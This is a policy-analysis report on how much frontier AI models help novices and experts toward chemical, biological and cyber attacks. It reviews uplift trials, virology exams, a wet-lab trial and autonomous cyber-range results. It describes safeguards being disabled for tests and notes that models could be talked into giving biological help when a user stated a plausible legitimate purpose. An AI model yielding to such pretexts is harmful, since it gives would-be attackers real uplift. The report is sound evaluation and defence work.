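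If that became common, it would undermine the usual objection that amateurs lack laboratory skill and would poison themselves. But an attacker would still have to get an order past the company that runs the laboratory, which can check customers, screen requests and keep records. The OPCW's experts say automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and they recommend monitoring the technology. They also want the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check.

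### The 2026 argument about novices

In February 2026, David Manheim argued in the forum post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* that AI had long since given novices meaningful help with chemical weapons, and that nobody had noticed because developers measured biological risk. He pointed out that Anthropic's lower threshold covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the company says it "primarily focus[es] on biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics". Likewise, OpenAI mentioned only biological harm when it explained its joint High rating.

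This is good evidence that developers had not looked closely at chemistry, but much weaker evidence that models had passed the threshold, because no one knows what the missing tests would have shown. Manheim's direct evidence was his own experience. He said OpenAI's o1 had been moderately good at working out how to make restricted ingredients, with some mistakes, and that newer models refused to answer. He said he would be very surprised if a model without working safeguards couldn't guide a novice through the process.

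A commenter replied that no amount of AI skill could replace controlled ingredients, specialised equipment and the practical ability to do the work without dying. Manheim answered that the equipment would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which even a very small terrorist group could afford. The commenter said that sum would buy enough for an assassination at best, and that mass casualties would require industrial quantities. Aum reportedly spent $30 million on its plant, which it built before the treaty against chemical weapons took effect.

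Manheim's and the commenter's cost estimates differ by a factor of several hundred or more, probably because they were pricing different weapons. Manheim's estimate may be right for a weapon that could kill a few people, and the commenter's for one that could kill hundreds. The Californian law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries lies between the two, and neither estimated the cost of an attack that size.

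Manheim also cited Urbina's experiment as a direct refutation, but it didn't cover ingredients, equipment or safe handling. The commenter replied that chemists had already discovered all the useful agents by the 1980s. If so, an attacker doesn't need to invent anything, which weakens the commenter's argument because it makes the knowledge problem easier. Both also cited conversations with unnamed experts, which readers can't check.

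Brent and McKelvey, who argue that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, give the best counterexample to the commenter's point about practical skill. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success shows that a determined attacker can do difficult chemistry, but it only partly answers the commenter, who thinks chemical weapons are more dangerous to make than explosives because the ingredients are both toxic and corrosive.

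The Norwegian case also illustrates the commenter's point that explosives are usually the easier choice. An attacker who becomes a better chemist with AI's help may make better explosives instead of a chemical weapon, which would keep the number of chemical attempts low even if each attempt became more likely to succeed. But Aum shows that some groups want chemical weapons anyway.

### A human trial that included chemistry

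Neither Manheim nor the commenter cited a controlled trial, but Amazon had published one a month earlier. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) describe a study of nearly 800 people by the security consultancy Nemesys Insights. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite model stayed below the company's danger threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It gave meaningful help only with the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans, and Amazon added safeguards in response.

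Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, explain the method in what appears to be the same study. For the chemical scenarios, they recruited people who had passed at least one college-level chemistry course or similar but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each participant wrote a plan for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and they worked in three groups:

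| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan with ordinary internet search | Revised the plan with the model |
| B | Wrote a plan with ordinary internet search | Did not take part |
| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

Specialists who didn't know which group had written a plan scored its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans from A and B shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch, and comparing group A's two versions shows whether it helps them improve one. The second comparison can overstate the model's help, because people may improve a plan by spending another day on it, and no group had a second day without the model.

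Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with the model sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's. But they confirmed "material" uplift, a gain both statistically significant and large enough to matter, only in the radiological domain. That finding suggests the method can detect uplift in at least one domain, which makes the lack of confirmed material uplift in chemistry more informative.

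This study was also probably much more sensitive than OpenAI's in 2024. If about 800 people were spread evenly over four domains and three groups, each group had about 67 people per domain. The first comparison would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations. For a single comparison in OpenAI's study to have the same chance, the gain had to be 0.7 standard deviations. The newer study could still have missed a smaller gain.

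The trial is evidence against a broad version of Manheim's claim, that ordinary access to any capable model already gives novices a large advantage in chemistry. It can't refute his narrower claim about models without safeguards. Krishna and colleagues credit the chemical result to Amazon's existing safety systems, so refusals may have held participants back, as they did in RAND's study. Much stronger models have also appeared since the trial. The participants only wrote plans, so the trial doesn't test the commenter's objection that novices would fail or hurt themselves in a laboratory.

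Other chemical tests are less like real work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with human participants for biology, but for chemistry it relies on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark. It acknowledges that a higher score doesn't by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons. Nova 2.0 Lite answered 71% of WMDP's chemistry questions correctly, up from 66% for an earlier Amazon model, but it is unclear whether that five-point gain makes the model more useful to an attacker.

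Amazon's automated tests also cover biology more than chemistry. One of them, WMDP, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Amazon also used three tests of whether a model can plan or correct laboratory procedures, all about biology. In its extra chemical test, the model had to recognise 105 chemicals from images and judge whether it should answer questions about them. That test is useful for checking refusals, but it doesn't measure whether the model could help someone whose reaction had failed.

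### Why the possible harm is smaller

Contagion gives developers a reason to test biology more, and it also led Sandbrink to rank pathogens above poisons. Poisoning twice as many people takes roughly twice as much poison, but a contagious agent spreads from person to person. Suppose a release infects 10 people and each case infects two more. The tenth round of infection then adds 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 cases. If the release had infected only five people, the outbreak would reach that level one round later. Real epidemics eventually slow down, but they grow without the attacker having to make more of the agent.

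A chemical attack also becomes harder as it gets bigger. More poison requires more ingredients, larger equipment and probably more helpers, any of which could attract attention. Good advice can reduce waste and mistakes, but a larger attack would still need more material. The material and handling factor of 0.1 in the two-factor model might therefore be reasonable for an attack on dozens of people but far too high for one on thousands.

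This is a strong argument for expecting the worst AI-enabled attack to be biological. It is much weaker evidence about which attack will come first, since the first attack could be small. It also applies only to contagious agents, which neither Aum nor the sender of the 2001 letters used in their attacks. Their agents were anthrax, which hardly ever spreads between people, and botulinum toxin, which never does. The harm in those cases, too, depended on how much the attacker released and how well.

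### What the joint category hides

Many institutions still treat biological and chemical weapons as one domain. A US State Department advisory board warned in 2023 that AI was "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). The grouping makes some sense, because both kinds of weapon require laboratory work and neither requires fissile material. Similar filters may also catch requests about both.

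Meta separates chemical and biological weapons partly by severity. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes one outcome in which people with low or moderate skill obtain medium-impact chemical or biological weapons, and another in which highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons. Meta's tests for both outcomes focus on biological agents, even though the first outcome also includes chemical weapons.

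A company's announcement that a model has crossed a joint threshold for chemical and biological weapons therefore doesn't establish when the model became useful to a chemical attacker. That may have happened a year earlier, or it may not have happened yet. If chemistry is easier to teach through text, a biological test will give too late a warning of the chemical risk, but the warning may come too early if the main obstacles are handling the chemicals and making enough of them.

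The problem extends to research that relies on the companies' tests. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on biological threats to assess whether language models help malicious novices. It names tacit knowledge as a key barrier that keeps models below the danger threshold. That may be true in chemistry too, but the two fields are supposed to differ in how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

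A better test would copy Active Site's laboratory trial, but with harmless chemicals that require similar skills. In 2024, Chaudhry and Klein of FLI called for developers to test explicitly whether their models could help with chemical weapons. The Federation of American Scientists based its 2026 report on workshops it held with FLI. These covered biosecurity, cyber, nuclear risk and military uses of AI, but none was devoted to chemistry.

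## Biology in 2025 and 2026, from exam questions to laboratory trials

Biology has had a laboratory trial, which chemistry lacks, and its exams are harder and its studies of planning better than those of 2024. The results seem to conflict on how much AI helps, mostly because the tests measure different skills.

A would-be attacker needs at least knowledge, troubleshooting ability and hands-on skill. Knowledge is what a person could in principle look up. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Hands-on skill is the physical part, such as measuring tiny volumes accurately or keeping cells free of contamination. An exam can measure a model's knowledge and some of its troubleshooting ability. A trial of written plans measures how well people gather and organise knowledge with a model's help. Only a laboratory trial requires people to notice a problem themselves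 and describe it to the model, and shows whether they can act on the advice.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), an exam on practical problems in virology laboratories. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. After reviewing and editing the questions and trying them on non-experts, SecureBio kept 322, of which 221 include an image. Test-takers can answer in their own words or by multiple choice.

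Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in their own fields. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

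The best score then rose more slowly. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest result so far and about eight points above o3's. The model outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Comparing the best models with experts therefore no longer shows which model is better, although these models still get almost half the questions wrong.

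These scores are strong evidence that models know a great deal about laboratory virology, but no score means that a person could do the work. Specialists who get nearly four in five of these questions wrong can still run experiments. The questions also give the model an expert's clear description of the problem, whereas a novice might not notice that anything was wrong or might leave out the detail that mattered.

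SecureBio also had three experienced biologists talk to GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total, with the outer content filter switched off. The model's answers on dangerous subjects tended to be general and to omit practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model could help novices, but that an experienced attacker might still use it to find the hardest parts of a project and choose a direction.

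### Planning with and without Claude

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer mistakes that would have caused a plan to fail.

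Later trials gave similar results. The ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 came from a trial of biologists with doctorates. In 2026 Anthropic reported another trial, with 33 participants, alongside its Claude Mythos Preview model. Biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged no plan fully workable.

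The ratio in this last trial is about 1.7. This is lower than for Opus 4.5, but it doesn't show that the newer model helped less, because the largest possible ratio shrinks as the control group's score rises. If the control group earns 0.37 of the marks, even a perfect score gives a ratio of only 2.7.

Anthropic contrasts its results with RAND's null result from 2024 and points out that models improved a lot in between, which probably explains part of the difference. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards, while refusals sent some of RAND's participants back to Google, so the two studies can't show how much of the difference came from better models.

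Anthropic had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic protocols. It saw no sign that Claude helped, and everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller barrier than many had suggested. It could equally mean that novices don't need AI for simple laboratory work.

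### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of Active Site's trial of 153 novices. Earlier public studies of laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or were short. The biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the trial, and Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Forum. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

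The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions.

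Participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The other two were a preliminary test of measuring liquids and a final task on measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

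Hong and colleagues had chosen their main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

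The main result is null because almost everyone failed. Only nine people completed the core tasks, five in the internet group and four in the group with models. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead, but it would have needed 13 in total, about two and a half times the internet group's rate, to show a statistically significant benefit.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

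Most signs of benefit came from parts of the work that more people could do. Participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average and had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21. The result for growing cells was significant, but it is weakened as evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions and was one of several comparisons.

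### What a gain of 1.4 times could mean

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

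The interval around this estimate includes a doubling, but a ratio of 1, which would mean AI makes no difference in the laboratory, is also well inside it. Some benefit is more likely than none. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight than a result from a measure chosen in advance, though ignoring it would mean relying on only nine successes.

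Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold uplift for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Their data therefore don't support multiplying the average 1.42-fold gain across the three tasks, which would give nearly threefold uplift.

The intervals do provide evidence against very large effects. In the two-factor model of an attack, perfect advice multiplied the chance of success in biology by 10 or 100, depending on how much practical skill the advice could supply. Mid-2025 models had a far smaller effect than either on novices' success at these tasks.

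Participants could use both o3, which had beaten most virologists on the VCT, and Claude Opus 4, which had helped people write much better plans. Weaker models therefore don't explain the contrast with the exam and the planning trials. Some of the difficulty was in getting good answers from the models. They gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. As a result, people with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

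Novices may also have used the models badly. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what went wrong. In a separate comparison on written biology tests, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but less accurate than the models alone. However, people in the Active Site trial who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells.

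Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone do a procedure may teach parts of it that written advice can't. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But they had a deadline and could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, limits that a determined attacker would not have to accept. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

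### The UK institute's results and the design of DNA

Britain's AISI reported larger effects in December 2025. According to Transformer, novices were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI tested this in a real laboratory. It also found that models were much more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments.

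The fivefold gain is compatible with Active Site's result because writing a workable protocol is different from carrying one out. The finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model is closer to what Active Site tested, but this statement can't establish uplift because it gives no success rate for people without a model. In Active Site's trial, five people with only the internet also completed all the core tasks.

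EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models had passed AISI's expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells, from start to finish. AISI thought that help from a model might still cut the work from weeks to days. A person who can check and join the pieces would benefit most, which makes this finding more worrying for expert uplift than for novice uplift.

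SecureBio saw a similar pattern with ABC-Bench, in which AI agents use software to complete practical biology tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the best models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical work but had mixed results on tasks that required creativity. SecureBio concluded that AI was widening access to some steps but could not yet automate the whole process.

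At least one of these weaknesses has been shrinking quickly. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) describes a RAND test in which eight models were asked to design DNA for a small laboratory synthesiser. Models released before GPT-5 consistently made an error that would have stopped the pieces from assembling correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it. In a separate check, a harmless design by an agent using the older o3 worked in living bacteria after minor changes to the laboratory protocol.

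GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, only two weeks before the Active Site trial ended, so participants did most of their DNA work with models from the generation that failed RAND's test. A repeat with newer models might go better at the stage where the advice was worst, although RAND tested agents working on their own rather than novices using them.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper, published on 31 December 2025, makes the strongest claim about what models could already do. They had made the same argument that June in a preprint, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Their evidence came from conversations with three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the argument was not a response to the latest models.

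*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that AI safety tests underestimate biological risk because the people who design them assume that making a biological weapon requires skill nobody can put into words. The paper tries to avoid this assumption by dividing tacit knowledge into smaller abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or responding to an unexpected result, and asking whether a model could describe each one, which would mean it is no longer tacit.

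Their main example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet. They think his work was more complicated than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses. They asked the three models for help with a biological test case and judged the instructions accurate. They also found that a user could persuade models to help by stating a plausible legitimate purpose, and they argue that similar guidance would apply to other viruses.

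The main gap in the argument is that nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. A novice may be unable to perform a skill even after a model has described it. If 2024 models had already removed the barrier, Active Site's participants should have gained more than they did from stronger models a year later. The Norwegian case can't show how much AI would add, because the man succeeded without a chatbot.

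Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that they were writing about motivated users. Active Site measured the average effect on paid volunteers, while an attack needs only one unusually able and persistent person. The trial's other results also give them some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Practical skills may be easier to learn than sceptics assume, with or without AI.

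Other sceptics doubt that a lack of skill is what prevents attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people who have the skill may not want to use it. Dario Amodei answers that many malicious people may lack only the ability, so one of them would eventually use an easy method if AI provided it. These trials cannot settle the disagreement because they do not measure intent.

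Other reports also describe laboratory work as an obstacle. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the gap between what AI can compute and what happens in a physical laboratory "a significant constraint". At a roundtable of more than 50 experts in June 2025, some participants said that tacit knowledge and the variability of living material made uplift hard to measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises the discussion, warns against assuming either that impressive answers lead to real ability or that today's obstacles will last.

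The evidence up to early 2026 supports that warning better than it supports either side's strongest claim. Brent and McKelvey are probably right that nobody should rely on tacit knowledge to keep novices out indefinitely. But their claim that models can already guide motivated users to a weapon goes further than the laboratory results, which show at most modest help with individual tasks.

### Trials with 2026 models

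Developers have tested 2026 models in trials of written work. Anthropic ran one alongside Mythos Preview, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes another that Reflection AI ran for its open-weight model Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

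The zeros suggest that neither model could help a typical novice complete this task in five hours. But the trial can't measure uplift because no group worked with only the internet. The one high score is also a reason for caution, since an attack doesn't require most novices to succeed. Refusals may also have limited participants' progress. Reflection AI says Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests.

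No laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published by November of that year. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running some. The delay is part of a wider problem. One participant at the 2025 roundtable complained that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Active Site's results are newer, but by late 2026 the models it tested were more than a year old.

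Repeating the trial with current models would help only if it were large enough or sensitive enough to detect a realistic effect. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate. That is more than three times as many as Active Site had. Fewer would be enough if researchers gave people more time or measured progress through each step, since far more people got partway than finished.

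## Cyber in 2025 and 2026, and why it advanced fastest

The main explanation for AI's rapid progress at hacking starts with how quickly attempts can be completed and checked. Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks and produced nine complete successes. By late 2026, in contrast, the best model typically needed less than a day for a whole simulated cyberattack, and a computer could check the result immediately.

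Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Over the same year the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose only from 43.8% to 52.0%. The comparison is rough because the tests aren't equally hard, and a small gain in skill can make many similar tasks possible at once.

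### Why models can learn hacking from practice

In AISI's basic cyber puzzles, a model has to find hidden text, and a program can instantly check its answer without an expert. Researchers call such tasks verifiable. Developers can let a model attempt thousands of verifiable tasks and reinforce what it did in the successful attempts, as they already do for mathematics and programming. Even if a model succeeded only once in 100 attempts, 10,000 attempts would give it about 100 successes to learn from.

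AISI uses its tasks to measure models and doesn't claim that developers train on similar ones, so the claim that this kind of training caused the rise in cyber scores is an inference. The timing fits, since AISI's fast trend begins in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and developers trained those models largely by this method.

Laboratory work gives much slower feedback. Cells take days to grow, somebody has to prepare and inspect the samples, and it may be unclear which step made an experiment fail. Transformer reports that AISI needed a real laboratory even to test novices' written protocols. A computer can mark exam questions, though, which may be why models beat virologists on exams well before anyone showed a clear benefit in the laboratory. This too is an inference.

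Hacking also takes place in software, where a model can act on its own, whereas in biology a person usually has to carry out the model's experiments. In AISI's hardest test, models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI observed this behaviour but didn't measure how much it speeds up progress. To see why it could matter, take an example with invented numbers. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.9³², or about 3%. If the model notices each failure and can retry that step once with the same chance of success, it gets each step right 99% of the time and finishes in about 72% of attempts. Retrying a step may take minutes in software, compared with weeks in a laboratory.

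Progress in programming probably carries over to hacking. AISI warned that cyber capabilities were emerging from general gains in AI, according to the news site gentic.news, and the OpenAI models that solved AISI's hardest test are general-purpose. Models have also improved about as fast on ordinary software tasks as on cyber tasks. But the two trends would look similar even if developers trained models for each skill separately and put more computing power into both.

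Finally, people can copy a working method with almost no effort or money, as they did with the stolen NSA tool used in NotPetya. Copying explains how quickly a danger spreads once it exists more than it explains why the models improved.

### The doubling time

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

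In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

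AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. Leaving out any single model moved AISI's own estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check can't detect errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. If experts overestimated those times for the hardest tasks, the newest models' horizons would be too long and the growth would look too fast.

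The tests were also becoming too easy. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. They did so even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

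A simple extrapolation uses the formula

*time horizon* = 16 minutes × 2^(*months* ÷ *doubling time*),

and counts the months from late September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out. Reaching a working day of eight hours means multiplying 16 minutes by 30, which takes about 4.9 doublings. Reaching 20 hours takes about 6.2.

| Doubling time | 8-hour tasks | 20-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | June 2027 | November 2027 |
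| 4.7 months | End of August 2027 | March 2028 |
| 5.0 months | October 2027 | May 2028 |
| 8.0 months | January 2029 | November 2029 |

Changing the doubling time from 4.7 to 8 months delays the eight-hour date by 16 months. The starting horizon matters less. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time, but if the best one had a horizon of 32 minutes, the dates in the 4.7-month row would be only 4.7 months earlier.

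Even the earliest date for an eight-hour horizon now looks too late. The 4.7-month curve gives a horizon of about 40 minutes for April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six tasks are too few to prove that the model's horizon was eight hours, but it was almost certainly much longer than 40 minutes. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that it can't show when AI will reach any particular level of danger.

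### From half an attack to a hardened network

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can combine many skills in one attack. The 32-step range simulates a small company network with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

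A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But the later version also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it, so the later version is probably somewhat better.

Completion rates can make progress look more sudden than it was. By the same arithmetic as before, raising a model's success rate at each of 32 steps from 95% to 98% would raise its chance of finishing from 19% to 52%. The difference between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview looks less dramatic when measured by steps completed, which rose from 16 to 22.

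Sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI now reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 it first reported. These results are a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but they don't make the capability less worrying. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

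AISI then built harder ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The earlier 32-step range was weakly defended and contained a route its designers had planted. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

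| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months after its predecessor, also cut the typical time and cost by more than 60%.

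The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow. This describes the trend so far, and AISI had recently been wrong about how long its own test would last.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, also without planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. The results still show large gains outside AISI's simulations, although neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

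### What the ranges leave out

AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test. The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network had no real users or cloud services, although most organisations now rely on the cloud.

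The setup error gave the models extra access, so the test provides strong evidence about what they could do inside a network but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately.

Other differences probably make real networks easier to attack. Many contain old, unmaintained equipment, which Zero Energy did not have. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An attacker might also get better results by spending more or guiding the model.

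Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. A small share could be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company is the victim. If a model succeeded against 1% of networks and each attempt cost $168, as in the test, each success would cost $16,800 on average. Real costs could be very different, and nobody has published the true success rate.

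AISI's tests on the ranges also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. Part of OpenAI's Critical level refers to many hardened real-world systems, which is a higher standard than success on one simulated network.

### Defenders have the same models

Defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding software flaws, and they can often use the best models before attackers can. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

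OpenAI later gave approved defenders a model with fewer restrictions, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In testing, it responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, and another version for defenders to 2%. Refusals may slow attackers, but judging by these figures, they can hinder defenders almost as much unless a company gives defenders separate access.

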